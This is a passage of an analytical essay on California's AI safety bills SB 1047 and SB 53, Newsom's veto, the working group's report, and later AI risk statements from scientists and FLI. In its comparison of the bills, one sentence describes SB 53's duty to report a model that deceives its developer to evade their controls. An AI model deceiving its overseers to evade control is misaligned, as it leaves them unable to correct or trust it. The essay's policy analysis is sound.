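Meta had the most to lose from limits on open models. People had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Markup. The company argued that developers would stop publishing models if they were held responsible for how others used those models. This was also the openness camp's strongest objection, and Meta's commercial interest does not make it wrong. Meta's Kevin McKinley called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

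Andreessen Horowitz found a flaw in the shutdown clause. Wiener had assured the firm that the clause covered only models within the developer's control. The firm replied that the draft set this limit for derivative models but not for the original model, and legislators later corrected the text.

The eight groups in the August coalition objected to the bill's purpose. They called mass-casualty harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause them. That was true, but it is a poor reason to reject a law meant to prevent the first case. They also cited research that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so "pose no existential threat". But the bill was largely about people misusing models, which they can do even if the models cannot learn independently.

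OpenAI argued for federal authority, saying that federal agencies had the expertise to assess chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the proposed board only to object that a state would be in charge of them.

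The federal government does know more about weapons than California, but Congress had passed no comparable law and could have overridden California's by passing one later. OpenAI also relied on Biden's executive order, which the Republican Party had promised to repeal. It suggested that states deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring instead. The company was content for California to regulate some of the harms the AI ethics camp cared about most, but opposed state rules on catastrophic risk.

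### Lofgren's letter and the present-harms argument

Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, used the ethics camp's argument against the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, Lofgren (2024) wrote that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs.

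Lofgren cited Kapoor and colleagues to support her claim that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, although their finding concerned the models of the time. She also cited NTIA's advice to monitor open weights rather than restrict them. Her claim that developers could switch off models that other companies had built on was outdated, as was Li's.

Businesses soon drew on her letter. Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) joined the opposition, complaining that the bill "overly emphasizes hypothetical risks" and neglected misinformation. OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also cited her, but mainly for her concerns about the economy and the bill's scope.

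On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They argued that it put too little emphasis on immediate problems such as deepfakes and disinformation, the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly, acknowledging that amendments had improved the bill but still opposing it. They preferred to prevent biological or chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools an attacker needs. Such controls would be useful with or without SB 1047, but would do nothing about cyberattacks.

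Lofgren and Eshoo drew on earlier counter-statements in the footnotes to this letter. They cited Mozilla's 2023 Joint Statement to argue that openness makes AI safer. They also cited a paper co-written by Deborah Raji, and testimony by Emily Bender that they said contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. These citations don't show that Bender or Raji opposed the bill, since people can be cited in letters they disagree with, as Bender was the year before in an FLI letter she rejected.

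Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August that California usually considers AI bills one at a time. He listed nine others, on subjects including deepfakes, election misinformation and automated decisions, and said that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some of them. His reply rebuts the charge that California was neglecting deepfakes or discrimination, but not Lofgren's points about the environment and lost jobs, since none of the nine bills was mainly about either.

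Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, answered the House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi accused them of a "false dichotomy" between short-term and long-term risks and agreed that California also needed laws against deepfakes. The AI ethics camp had complained that warnings of catastrophe pushed aside rules on present harms. Here, lawmakers used those harms as a reason to reject SB 1047, although rejecting it would not have protected anyone from deepfakes.

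### Anthropic's conditional support

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered on 23 July to support the bill if legislators accepted a long list of amendments (Anthropic, 2024). It mainly asked that the state stop deciding in advance which precautions were good enough. Companies would instead publish their own safety protocols, and would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

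Anthropic argued that a court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, because the manufacturer cannot prevent that use. An AI developer, however, can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic's comparison is better than Mozilla's comparison to a word processor, at least for closed models.

The table compares some of the requests with the outcome.

| What Anthropic wanted | Did legislators agree? |
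|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Yes, but a state agency received some of its powers |
| Almost no enforcement before harm occurs | Partly; the attorney general could still seek a court order |
| Count the quality of a safety protocol when judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by cloud computing companies | No |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | No |
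| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | No |

Wiener said the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Together with the company's dated request, his statement is strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the text. Anthropic had also asked for a fine-tuning threshold of at least $10 million, though Wiener credited that threshold to the open-source community.

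In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this". The company especially liked the requirement to be honest about safety protocols, because nothing stopped a developer from making misleading claims about its tests. Complying would have been less expensive for Anthropic, which already had such a protocol, than for a competitor without one.

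Its preference for liability after a disaster has a serious weakness, because a developer may be unable to pay damages for mass casualties, and no payment would undo them. The final bill addressed this only partly, by keeping the attorney general's power to act on an imminent threat to public safety.

### Letters from company employees

Some people inside the companies disagreed with their employers. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had called for better protection for people who report dangers. They warned of present harms such as inequality and misinformation as well as future ones such as human extinction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted their letter at the start of its analysis of SB 1047 and recommended stronger whistleblower protections, which legislators added to the bill. Lofgren supported these protections,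 and The Markup noted that the big companies said little about them in their letters.

Employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google later signed a letter in favour of the bill, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Opposition inside the companies was therefore not unanimous, though the letter doesn't show what most employees thought.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI employees, wrote their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) the day after the company announced its opposition to SB 1047. They said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. They pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and that OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required. They added that OpenAI had threatened to leave the European Union over its AI Act but had not left.

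Saunders and Kokotajlo also accused OpenAI of having GPT-4 deployed in India in violation of its own safety procedures. Kokotajlo told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because no model of that period was large and costly enough for the bill's main duties to apply. The incident is better evidence that voluntary procedures can fail.

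### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".

The R Street coalition had earlier made the related objection that, because computing gets cheaper, a company could train a model for just over $100 million and face regulation, while a competitor trained a similar one six months later for less and faced none. Both objections identify a real weakness in a limit based on cost. But Newsom's complaint that the bill missed dangerous small models is a reason to regulate more developers, the opposite of what the openness camp wanted.

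Newsom also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or involved critical decisions or sensitive data. He objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied on his Substack, thezvi, that the bill did not restrict functions at all and addressed only whether a model was safe to release.

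Rules based on the setting in which AI is used work well for many of the harms that concern the AI ethics camp. For example, a regulator can set standards for software that screens job applicants or patients without knowing how large the model is. Such rules work much less well against catastrophic misuse, for the reason the bill's academic supporters had given.

Newsom rejected two of the industry's other arguments, that there was "no problem here to solve" and that California had no role in regulating national security risks. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. His veto message did not mention open source, perjury or the shutdown clause, so it is not evidence that those objections persuaded him.

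Newsom's wording most closely matches Lofgren's. She had supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and he used exactly those words about federal guidance. He also demanded "empirical evidence and science", as she had. Newsom's staff may have borrowed from her letter, but he cited nobody. He had warned against overregulation in May, before any of the August letters, and told a conference in September that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

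Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Newsom, however, had just refused to leave the issue to the federal government, and he asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li to propose guardrails for a future state law, Fortune reported.

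## From the veto to California's SB 53

Newsom gave Fei-Fei Li, the best-known academic critic of the vetoed SB 1047, a large part in planning its successor. She led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. They released a draft report on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published the final version on 17 June.

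People from both sides of the fight over SB 1047 took part. Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the letter asking for a veto, was a senior adviser. The draft's reviewers included Ion Stoica, who had signed the same letter, and Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had written to Newsom in support of the bill. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had co-written the 2024 paper on marginal risk. Deborah Raji, who had signed Mozilla's Joint Statement, was in the writing and editing group.

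### What the working group recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" policy, in which the state relies on what companies know about their own models but makes sure others can check it.

Their view of evidence weakened one of the main objections to SB 1047. The R Street coalition had called mass-casualty harms theoretical, and Newsom had demanded empirical evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. They also reported that evidence of danger had grown since their March draft. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards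 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But Bommasani and colleagues kept the openness camp's standard and told policymakers to focus on marginal risk. That standard is compatible with their view of evidence, because a test can compare a model with a search engine before anyone has been hurt.

On transparency, the group cited a 2024 index of how much major developers disclosed. The average score was 32% for the sources of training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models after release. The group wanted developers to publicly disclose more about all three, and about their security and pre-release testing. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had demanded disclosure of training data two years earlier.

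Bommasani and colleagues warned that disclosure often fails to make companies accountable unless outsiders can verify it. They therefore supported a legal safe harbour for independent testers and cited the March 2024 open letter that had asked for one. Legislators did not include this protection in SB 53.

The group found a gap in whistleblower protections. Existing laws mostly protect people who report a violation of the law, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The group suggested that legislators consider protecting people who report such breaches too. It also raised the question of whether to cover contractors, which would make companies more accountable but increase their costs.

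Bommasani and colleagues advised against general thresholds based on company size, because a small developer such as DeepSeek can build a powerful model. They thought the computing power used in training should serve at most as a first filter, because it does not show how many people use a model and more efficient methods quickly make any fixed number outdated. They considered thresholds based on dangers found in testing and on real-world impact more promising, but acknowledged that reliable tests were scarce and that developers of open models often cannot tell how people use them.

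The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* was one of the responses to the March draft. The working group then expanded its discussion of openness and strengthened its criticism of limits based only on computing power. It attributed the revisions partly to feedback but summarised the comments without names, so outsiders cannot tell whether the alliance caused either change.

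### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

Scott Wiener also wrote the next bill, SB 53. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It took effect in January 2026.

The table compares the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 with the signed text of SB 53, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The last column gives the evidence that critics or the working group influenced each change. This evidence is either a drafter's statement or dated texts, which show only that critics objected before the change was made.

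| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such duty | Dated texts: opponents attacked the "kill switch" in 2024 |
| Liability | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms; no release if the risk is unreasonable; damages, and penalties tied to the cost of training | No duty of care and no new liability for harm; up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure rules or the company's own framework | Dated texts: companies and investors attacked the liability rules in 2024 |
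| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None; companies describe how they use outside assessors | None; the working group had recommended outside assessment |
| Safety frameworks | Publish a safety protocol without trade secrets | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | Drafter's statement crediting the working group |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Dated texts: Anthropic asked for 15 days in July 2024 |
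| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on severe risks | Only employees whose job is to deal with those risks | Dated texts: Anthropic asked for narrower protection in July 2024 |
| CalCompute | Plan due by January 2026, if the legislature funded the work | Plan due by January 2027, on the same condition | No change except the date |

In *What They Are Saying*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53's rules on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers as drawing on the working group's report, and the legislature praised the group's "sound principles" in the opening of the law. These statements are strong evidence that the group, led by a former critic, shaped the law, but weaker evidence that the 2024 letters did, because neither Wiener's office nor the legislature mentioned them.

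Anthropic's requests match the new law most closely. SB 53 includes three changes that Anthropic requested and legislators refused in 2024: a 15-day deadline for incident reports, narrower whistleblower protections and no requirement for cloud computing companies to check their customers. The deadline is exactly the one Anthropic requested, which makes a coincidence less likely, although other companies may have wanted the same changes. But SB 53 leaves out the liability for poor safety protocols that Anthropic also proposed.

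Legislators also changed what counts as an incident. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, but SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. A criminal might need months to build a weapon with a stolen model, so officials could first hear of the theft after people had died. This definition is too narrow for theft, although Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow one so that reports would not overwhelm officials. SB 53 is more demanding about deception, requiring companies to report a model that deceives them to evade their controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

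Wiener's office described SB 53 as creating CalCompute, but the law only sets up a 14-member consortium to plan it, and only if the legislature provides the money. Three seats would go to unions and three to ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. Unlike LAION's petition, SB 53 does not specify the computing cluster's size. It also sets no budget. Bommasani and colleagues had treated public funding for computing as outside their remit, so this part of the law came from SB 1047, not from their report.

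### A better law or a weaker one

Criticism produced a better law for open models. SB 53 does not require developers to control copies that others have downloaded. It defines a frontier developer as someone who uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. On the most natural reading, a start-up that makes small changes to Meta's model does not take on Meta's duties. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, which protects the start-ups investors had worried about.

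SB 53 also turned voluntary promises into legal duties. If a large company writes in its framework that it will test every model for knowledge of biological weapons, the attorney general can sue it for skipping the test. If an employee who works on such risks reports the omission, the company cannot lawfully fire them for it, because breaking the framework now breaks the law. This closes much of the gap the working group found. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

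On the opposite reading, criticism removed the parts of SB 1047 that could bind companies. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes the vetoed bill as "a stricter version of the new law." Suppose a company's tests show that its new model could help someone make a nerve agent. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the company may release the model if its own framework allows it and the company publishes a summary of the test results. The company can also weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

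SB 53's fines are also small. The maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. SB 1047's maximum was at least $10 million, though only for violations that caused harm or imminently threatened the public. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but SB 53's section on fines does not apply to them.

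The second reading is more convincing on release and audits. Legislators had already limited SB 1047's shutdown rule to models a developer controls, so dropping the rule did not help open models any further. The working group had recommended independent assessment, so its report does not justify dropping audits. Still, the vetoed bill never had legal force, and nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed a stricter bill in 2025.

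The objections Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, which he signed, so they do not explain the difference between the two texts. SB 53 covers only the largest models and ignores whether people use a model in a high-risk setting. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue threshold for its main duties. Legislators did acknowledge that models from smaller companies might become dangerous, and they told a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

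Lofgren's complaint about present harms would also apply to SB 53, which covers only catastrophic risk. The working group had set aside AI's effects on jobs and the environment. California dealt with some of these harms separately, as Wiener had said it would. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed laws that ban employers from relying on AI to decide whom to fire and require them to give notice when AI causes mass layoffs, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

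### Who changed sides

Li is the clearest example of a critic who accepted the new law. In a joint statement published by the Office of the Governor of California in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes wrote that SB 53 "moves us towards" the principles in their report. The endorsement was measured, and all three had an interest in the success of a law based on their work. Gonzalez and Stoica had contributed to the report, but it endorsed no legislation, so their participation does not show that they supported SB 53.

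Many of SB 53's supporters had also backed SB 1047. Stuart Russell, one of them, welcomed the new bill and repeated the comparison with sandwich shops. Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, was again one of three sponsors, according to the California Legislature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not sponsor the new bill. Eight senators voted against SB 53 despite its milder text.

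### SB 813 and the return of audits

Supporters of another bill, SB 813, said they had won over more people. Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a voluntary system in which independent organisations would check AI models. Scholars and researchers backed it in an *Open Letter* to California lawmakers, separate from the 2024 letter that asked for a veto. They called the plan "novel and promising", hoped it would support innovation while reducing the risk of harm to people and property, and made no further demand. Fathom, the non-profit that published the letter, co-sponsored the bill and says it takes no corporate money.

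The newsletter Decoded reported that SB 813 was attracting people who had opposed SB 1047, the previous year's broader bill. Senator Jerry McNerney's office reprinted the opening of that report in *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, but the excerpt names none of them. The scholars' letter does not mention SB 1047, so it does not show that anyone had changed sides. A former opponent could also have signed it without abandoning an objection to SB 1047. For example, a researcher who feared that compulsory rules would stop companies from publishing models could still support a voluntary check.

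Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. McNerney said SB 813 put one of the main recommendations of the governor's experts into law, according to La Nación's *las leyes en California que regulan el uso de la IA*. Because McNerney drafted the bill, his statement is strong evidence that the working group influenced it.

From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law will have to register. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or take jobs in which a financial interest could affect their judgement. AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying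 Independent AI Auditors* explains that companies do not have to hire an auditor. They have an incentive to do so, because an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm.

On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the new laws' deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen California's AI safety rules. Mondaq reports that the order raises the possibility of independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and a government-verified "kill switch". Two years earlier, opponents of SB 1047 had attacked its shutdown rule as a "kill switch". If legislators revive the idea, they will again have to decide what a developer should do about copies of its model on other people's computers.

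## How later risk statements treated present harms and openness

The scientists and campaigners who wrote later statements on AI risk responded to some of the complaints about present harms, but offered much less to the defenders of open models. They could have ignored the critics of 2023 because they needed only people willing to sign, whereas Scott Wiener had to change his bill because he needed a governor's signature.

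### Five later texts

In October 2023, the same month as Mozilla's Joint Statement, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposed a programme for governments and companies. Its 24 authors included Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and David Krueger, who had helped promote the extinction statement. *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024.

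Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at a United Nations meeting in September 2025, according to the French Center for AI Safety (2025). FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. In March 2026 it released a much broader text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), drafted with unions, religious groups and campaigners.

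| Text | Present harms | Concentrated power | Exemptions for smaller, narrow or open models | Who decides | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 paper | Misinformation and discrimination | Named as a danger, with no proposal on market power | Lighter rules for small, predictable models, to protect academic research | Expert regulators | A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethics; registration; readiness to license exceptionally capable systems |
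| May 2024 version | The same, plus research on bias | The same | The same, but only "low-risk" academic research | Expert regulators, with the burden of proof on developers | The same, plus written safety arguments and access for auditors |
| Red lines call | Disinformation and human rights violations, as risks AI could "escalate" | Not mentioned | None | Governments | An international agreement by the end of 2026 |
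| Superintelligence statement | None; lists harms superintelligence might cause | Not mentioned, apart from "disempowerment" | Covers only superintelligence | Scientists and the public | A prohibition until both are satisfied |
| Pro-Human declaration | Exploitation of children, addiction, loss of privacy | A full section, including a rule against AI monopolies | Some rules cover only "powerful" or "highly autonomous" systems | Independent overseers, with democratic support for major changes | 33 principles on control, liability, children and liberty |

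None of the five texts exempts open models or even mentions open weights.

### Present harms in the scientists' paper

In their October paper, Bengio and colleagues answered the charge that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. They wrote that misinformation and discrimination by algorithms were "already evident today", and that choosing between these and future dangers was "not a question of either/or". They argued that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. For example, they expected competition to push companies to cut back on expensive human checks of AI decisions. Cutting these checks today may lead a bank to wrongly refuse someone a loan, and could lead a company to lose control of a far more capable system.

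There is good evidence that this passage was a reply to the AI ethics camp. Jan Brauner, one of the paper's two lead authors, had written the Time essay on present harms and extinction that August with Alan Chan, who had signed FAccT's statement. Bengio and colleagues cited the essay in this passage. They also cited a June 2023 document in which the Center for AI Safety, within weeks of publishing a statement that mentioned only extinction, collected existing policy proposals on "present and future harms". Brauner's essay is close to a drafter's statement, the best grade of evidence, but it shows only that he was answering the objection, not that critics had changed his mind.

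The paper's main proposals would still do little about discrimination. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to focus their scrutiny on a few models trained on "billion-dollar supercomputers", but a landlord can reject tenants with a simple scoring program. The researchers also warned of AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors" but, like FLI in its pause letter, proposed nothing to reduce AI companies' market power.

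### What changed between the two versions

The Science article kept the "either/or" passage. But Bengio and colleagues made several changes that bear on their critics' demands:

- They added "inclusive AI development" to the research they wanted companies and governments to fund. This meant finding ways to reduce bias and to build in the values of the many populations AI will affect.
- They had asked governments to register models, and now wanted developers to register key information about their data sets too.
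- They wanted regulators to make frontier developers give outside auditors full access to their models from the start of development, including the ability to fine-tune them.
- They wanted developers to prove that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, through a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that outsiders can check.

The clause on data sets resembles the demand by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors that the law make developers disclose their training data. But the clause would give the information to regulators, not necessarily to artists who want to know whether a company used their work. Access for auditors is close to what independent researchers requested in March 2024, but they also wanted protection for people whom neither a company nor a regulator had chosen.

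These changes appear in dated drafts, so they are only the second grade of evidence. Science's editors or reviewers may have asked for some of them, and AI-risk researchers had their own reasons to want audits.

Bengio and colleagues moved away from the openness camp on the burden of proof. In March 2024, Mozilla and CDT had asked the government to restrict open models only if it had clear evidence of marginal risk. Two months later, Bengio and colleagues wanted frontier developers to show that their systems were safe. Which rule is better depends on whether society could repair the harm.

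The revised article also suggested rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Bengio and colleagues said governments needed policies they could adopt "despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines". This sensibly answers critics who thought the AI-risk camp was exaggerating, because a sceptic could accept a rule for dangerous models while expecting no model ever to trigger it.

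### The red lines call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It named engineered pandemics as a danger, along with disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations".

The campaign did not say where the red lines should be. In its FAQ, it gave examples, including bans on mass surveillance, on AI that pretends to be human and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. But it said that it endorsed no specific red line and that its answers might not represent every signatory. It called red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states could agree. The statement set a deadline, but its wording was minimal, so someone who cared only about surveillance and someone who cared only about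 biological weapons could both sign it.

The organisers cited a 2021 recommendation to ban mass surveillance by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. All 193 of its member states had adopted the recommendation two years before the first counter-statements. An account hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, traced the call to earlier appeals by AI scientists and to a public consultation for the 2025 Paris summit. Campaigners against surveillance may well have influenced UNESCO, but the clause is not evidence of a concession to the critics of the 2023 letters.

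The organisers later held six workshops in five countries and reported that the same six subjects came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Discrimination and labour exploitation were not among them. This may be partly because a red line is a ban, which does not suit every harm. Governments can ban social scoring altogether, but a hospital that uses a biased program to choose patients usually needs a fairer program and a way for patients to appeal.

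The call also left the decisions to governments and experts. The unions and rights groups that wrote to Sunak in 2023 had wanted affected communities to take part as equals. The organisers of the red lines call invited civil society groups to their workshops, but expected "scientific-diplomatic dialogues" to define the lines.

### Superintelligence and public support

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists harms short of extinction and includes a condition of public support, both of which the four Stochastic Parrots authors might have welcomed. FLI called for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could do this "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in". FLI did not say who would impose or enforce the prohibition.

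The Future of Life Institute listed the harms in an introduction above the signed text: economic obsolescence, disempowerment, risks to national security, and losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. It put possible extinction last, introduced by the word "even". Extinction had been the only AI danger named in the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023.

FLI conceded less than it appears to, because it widened the list of possible catastrophes without adding a present harm. It was describing what superintelligence might do to people in the future. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had written about workers already traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems and artists whose work companies had already taken. A ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built, would not help either group.

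The condition of public support is more substantial. Even if most scientists agreed that a company could build superintelligence safely, FLI's proposal would still require the company to wait for public support. This gives the public a veto, which the four authors had not explicitly demanded in 2023.

If 70% of voters approved of developing superintelligence, while most translators and delivery drivers objected because they expected to lose their work, FLI's condition of public support would probably be met. The four authors' demand would not be, because they wanted the people AI affects most to help shape it, and a majority can outvote those people. They also wanted this for systems already in use, whereas FLI's condition applies only to superintelligence. FLI did not explain whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament would count as public support, or how one country's approval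 would affect people elsewhere.

The resemblance is the weakest kind of evidence that FLI was responding to the four. FLI had already objected to decisions by "unelected tech leaders" in its pause letter. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had come closer to the condition in 2023, when they asked whether any democratic majority wanted godlike AI. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, made the same point in a press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." In the same release, Bengio asked for the public to have "a much stronger say", but neither he nor Aguirre credited a critic.

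FLI's evidence of what the public wanted was a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark used the 5% figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That is an exaggeration, because the other 95% may include people who were undecided or wanted only modest rules.

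FLI borrowed more clearly from its allies. It said the statement aimed to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" opposed to the race. The Center for AI Safety had used the same 12 words to introduce the extinction statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported in 2023. Such a long match is hard to explain unless FLI used that text as a model. The Center for AI Safety also said the new statement built on earlier letters, including its own.

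The *Statement on Superintelligence* was brief, which again attracted signatures and left room for disagreement about what people had signed. Dawn reported more than 30,000 signatures for the pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015 for the superintelligence statement. Russell signed the statement and said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings are possible because nobody knows whether scientists will ever agree that superintelligence is safe.

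### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Nguyen reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, an article for The Verge, that about 90 people met at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 to work on FLI's next text. They included church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives. FLI wrote the preamble, and at least 94% of those present approved each of the other proposals.

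Several of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* closely match demands that Bender, Gebru and their two co-authors made in 2023. The four had written that accountability lies with the builders of AI systems, not the systems themselves. The declaration likewise states that AI "must not be able to act as a liability shield" for those who deploy it. It calls for clear labels on synthetic media, which the four wanted people to be able to recognize. They had also complained of hype, and the declaration asks companies to be honest about what their systems can and cannot do. It also calls for a right to have personal data deleted from training sets.

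More surprisingly, FLI used the 2026 preamble to warn of an "influential fringe" that "advocates altering or replacing humanity". In 2023 the four had linked FLI itself to a longtermist vision of "posthumans" colonising space, and the warning resembles Gebru and Torres's own criticism. But many religious conservatives also object to transhumanism. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies explained his support for the declaration by accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project", according to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026).

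FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its Futures Program, told Nguyen this was "a very deliberate design choice", because companies had come to dominate the discussion at other events. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed an earlier set of FLI principles in 2017. Excluding companies addresses one complaint in the 2023 letter to Sunak, that corporations were trying to shape the rules, but not the complaint about a closed-door event. FLI chose the guests, and they did not know who else was coming until they arrived.

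The 33 principles omit important parts of the AI ethics camp's case. None mentions discrimination or bias, AI's energy use, the artists whose work companies take, or the workers who filter training data. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American union movement, supported the "spirit" of the principles but published a supplement that addressed some of these gaps. It asked for copyright protection, collective bargaining, safeguards against discriminatory outcomes, and a role for workers in research and development. It also refused to concede that the adoption of AI was inevitable, much as the four had rejected FLI's apparent acceptance of the race towards larger models.

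### Other reasons for the new wording

When the drafters explained the declaration, they mostly cited causes other than the counter-statements. Aguirre told Nguyen that it reflected a change in the world: former colleagues now ran large corporations that raced one another, fewer people held power over AI, and the Trump administration had removed restraints on the companies. He was explaining why FLI had come to worry more about concentrated power. Critics had given the same warning in 2023, so events may have persuaded FLI that the critics were right.

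Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the text although she missed the meeting. She told Nguyen that her union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". The union had already written its own guardrails for AI in schools. If two groups reach similar conclusions separately, a clause that matches both their positions is not evidence that either conceded anything.

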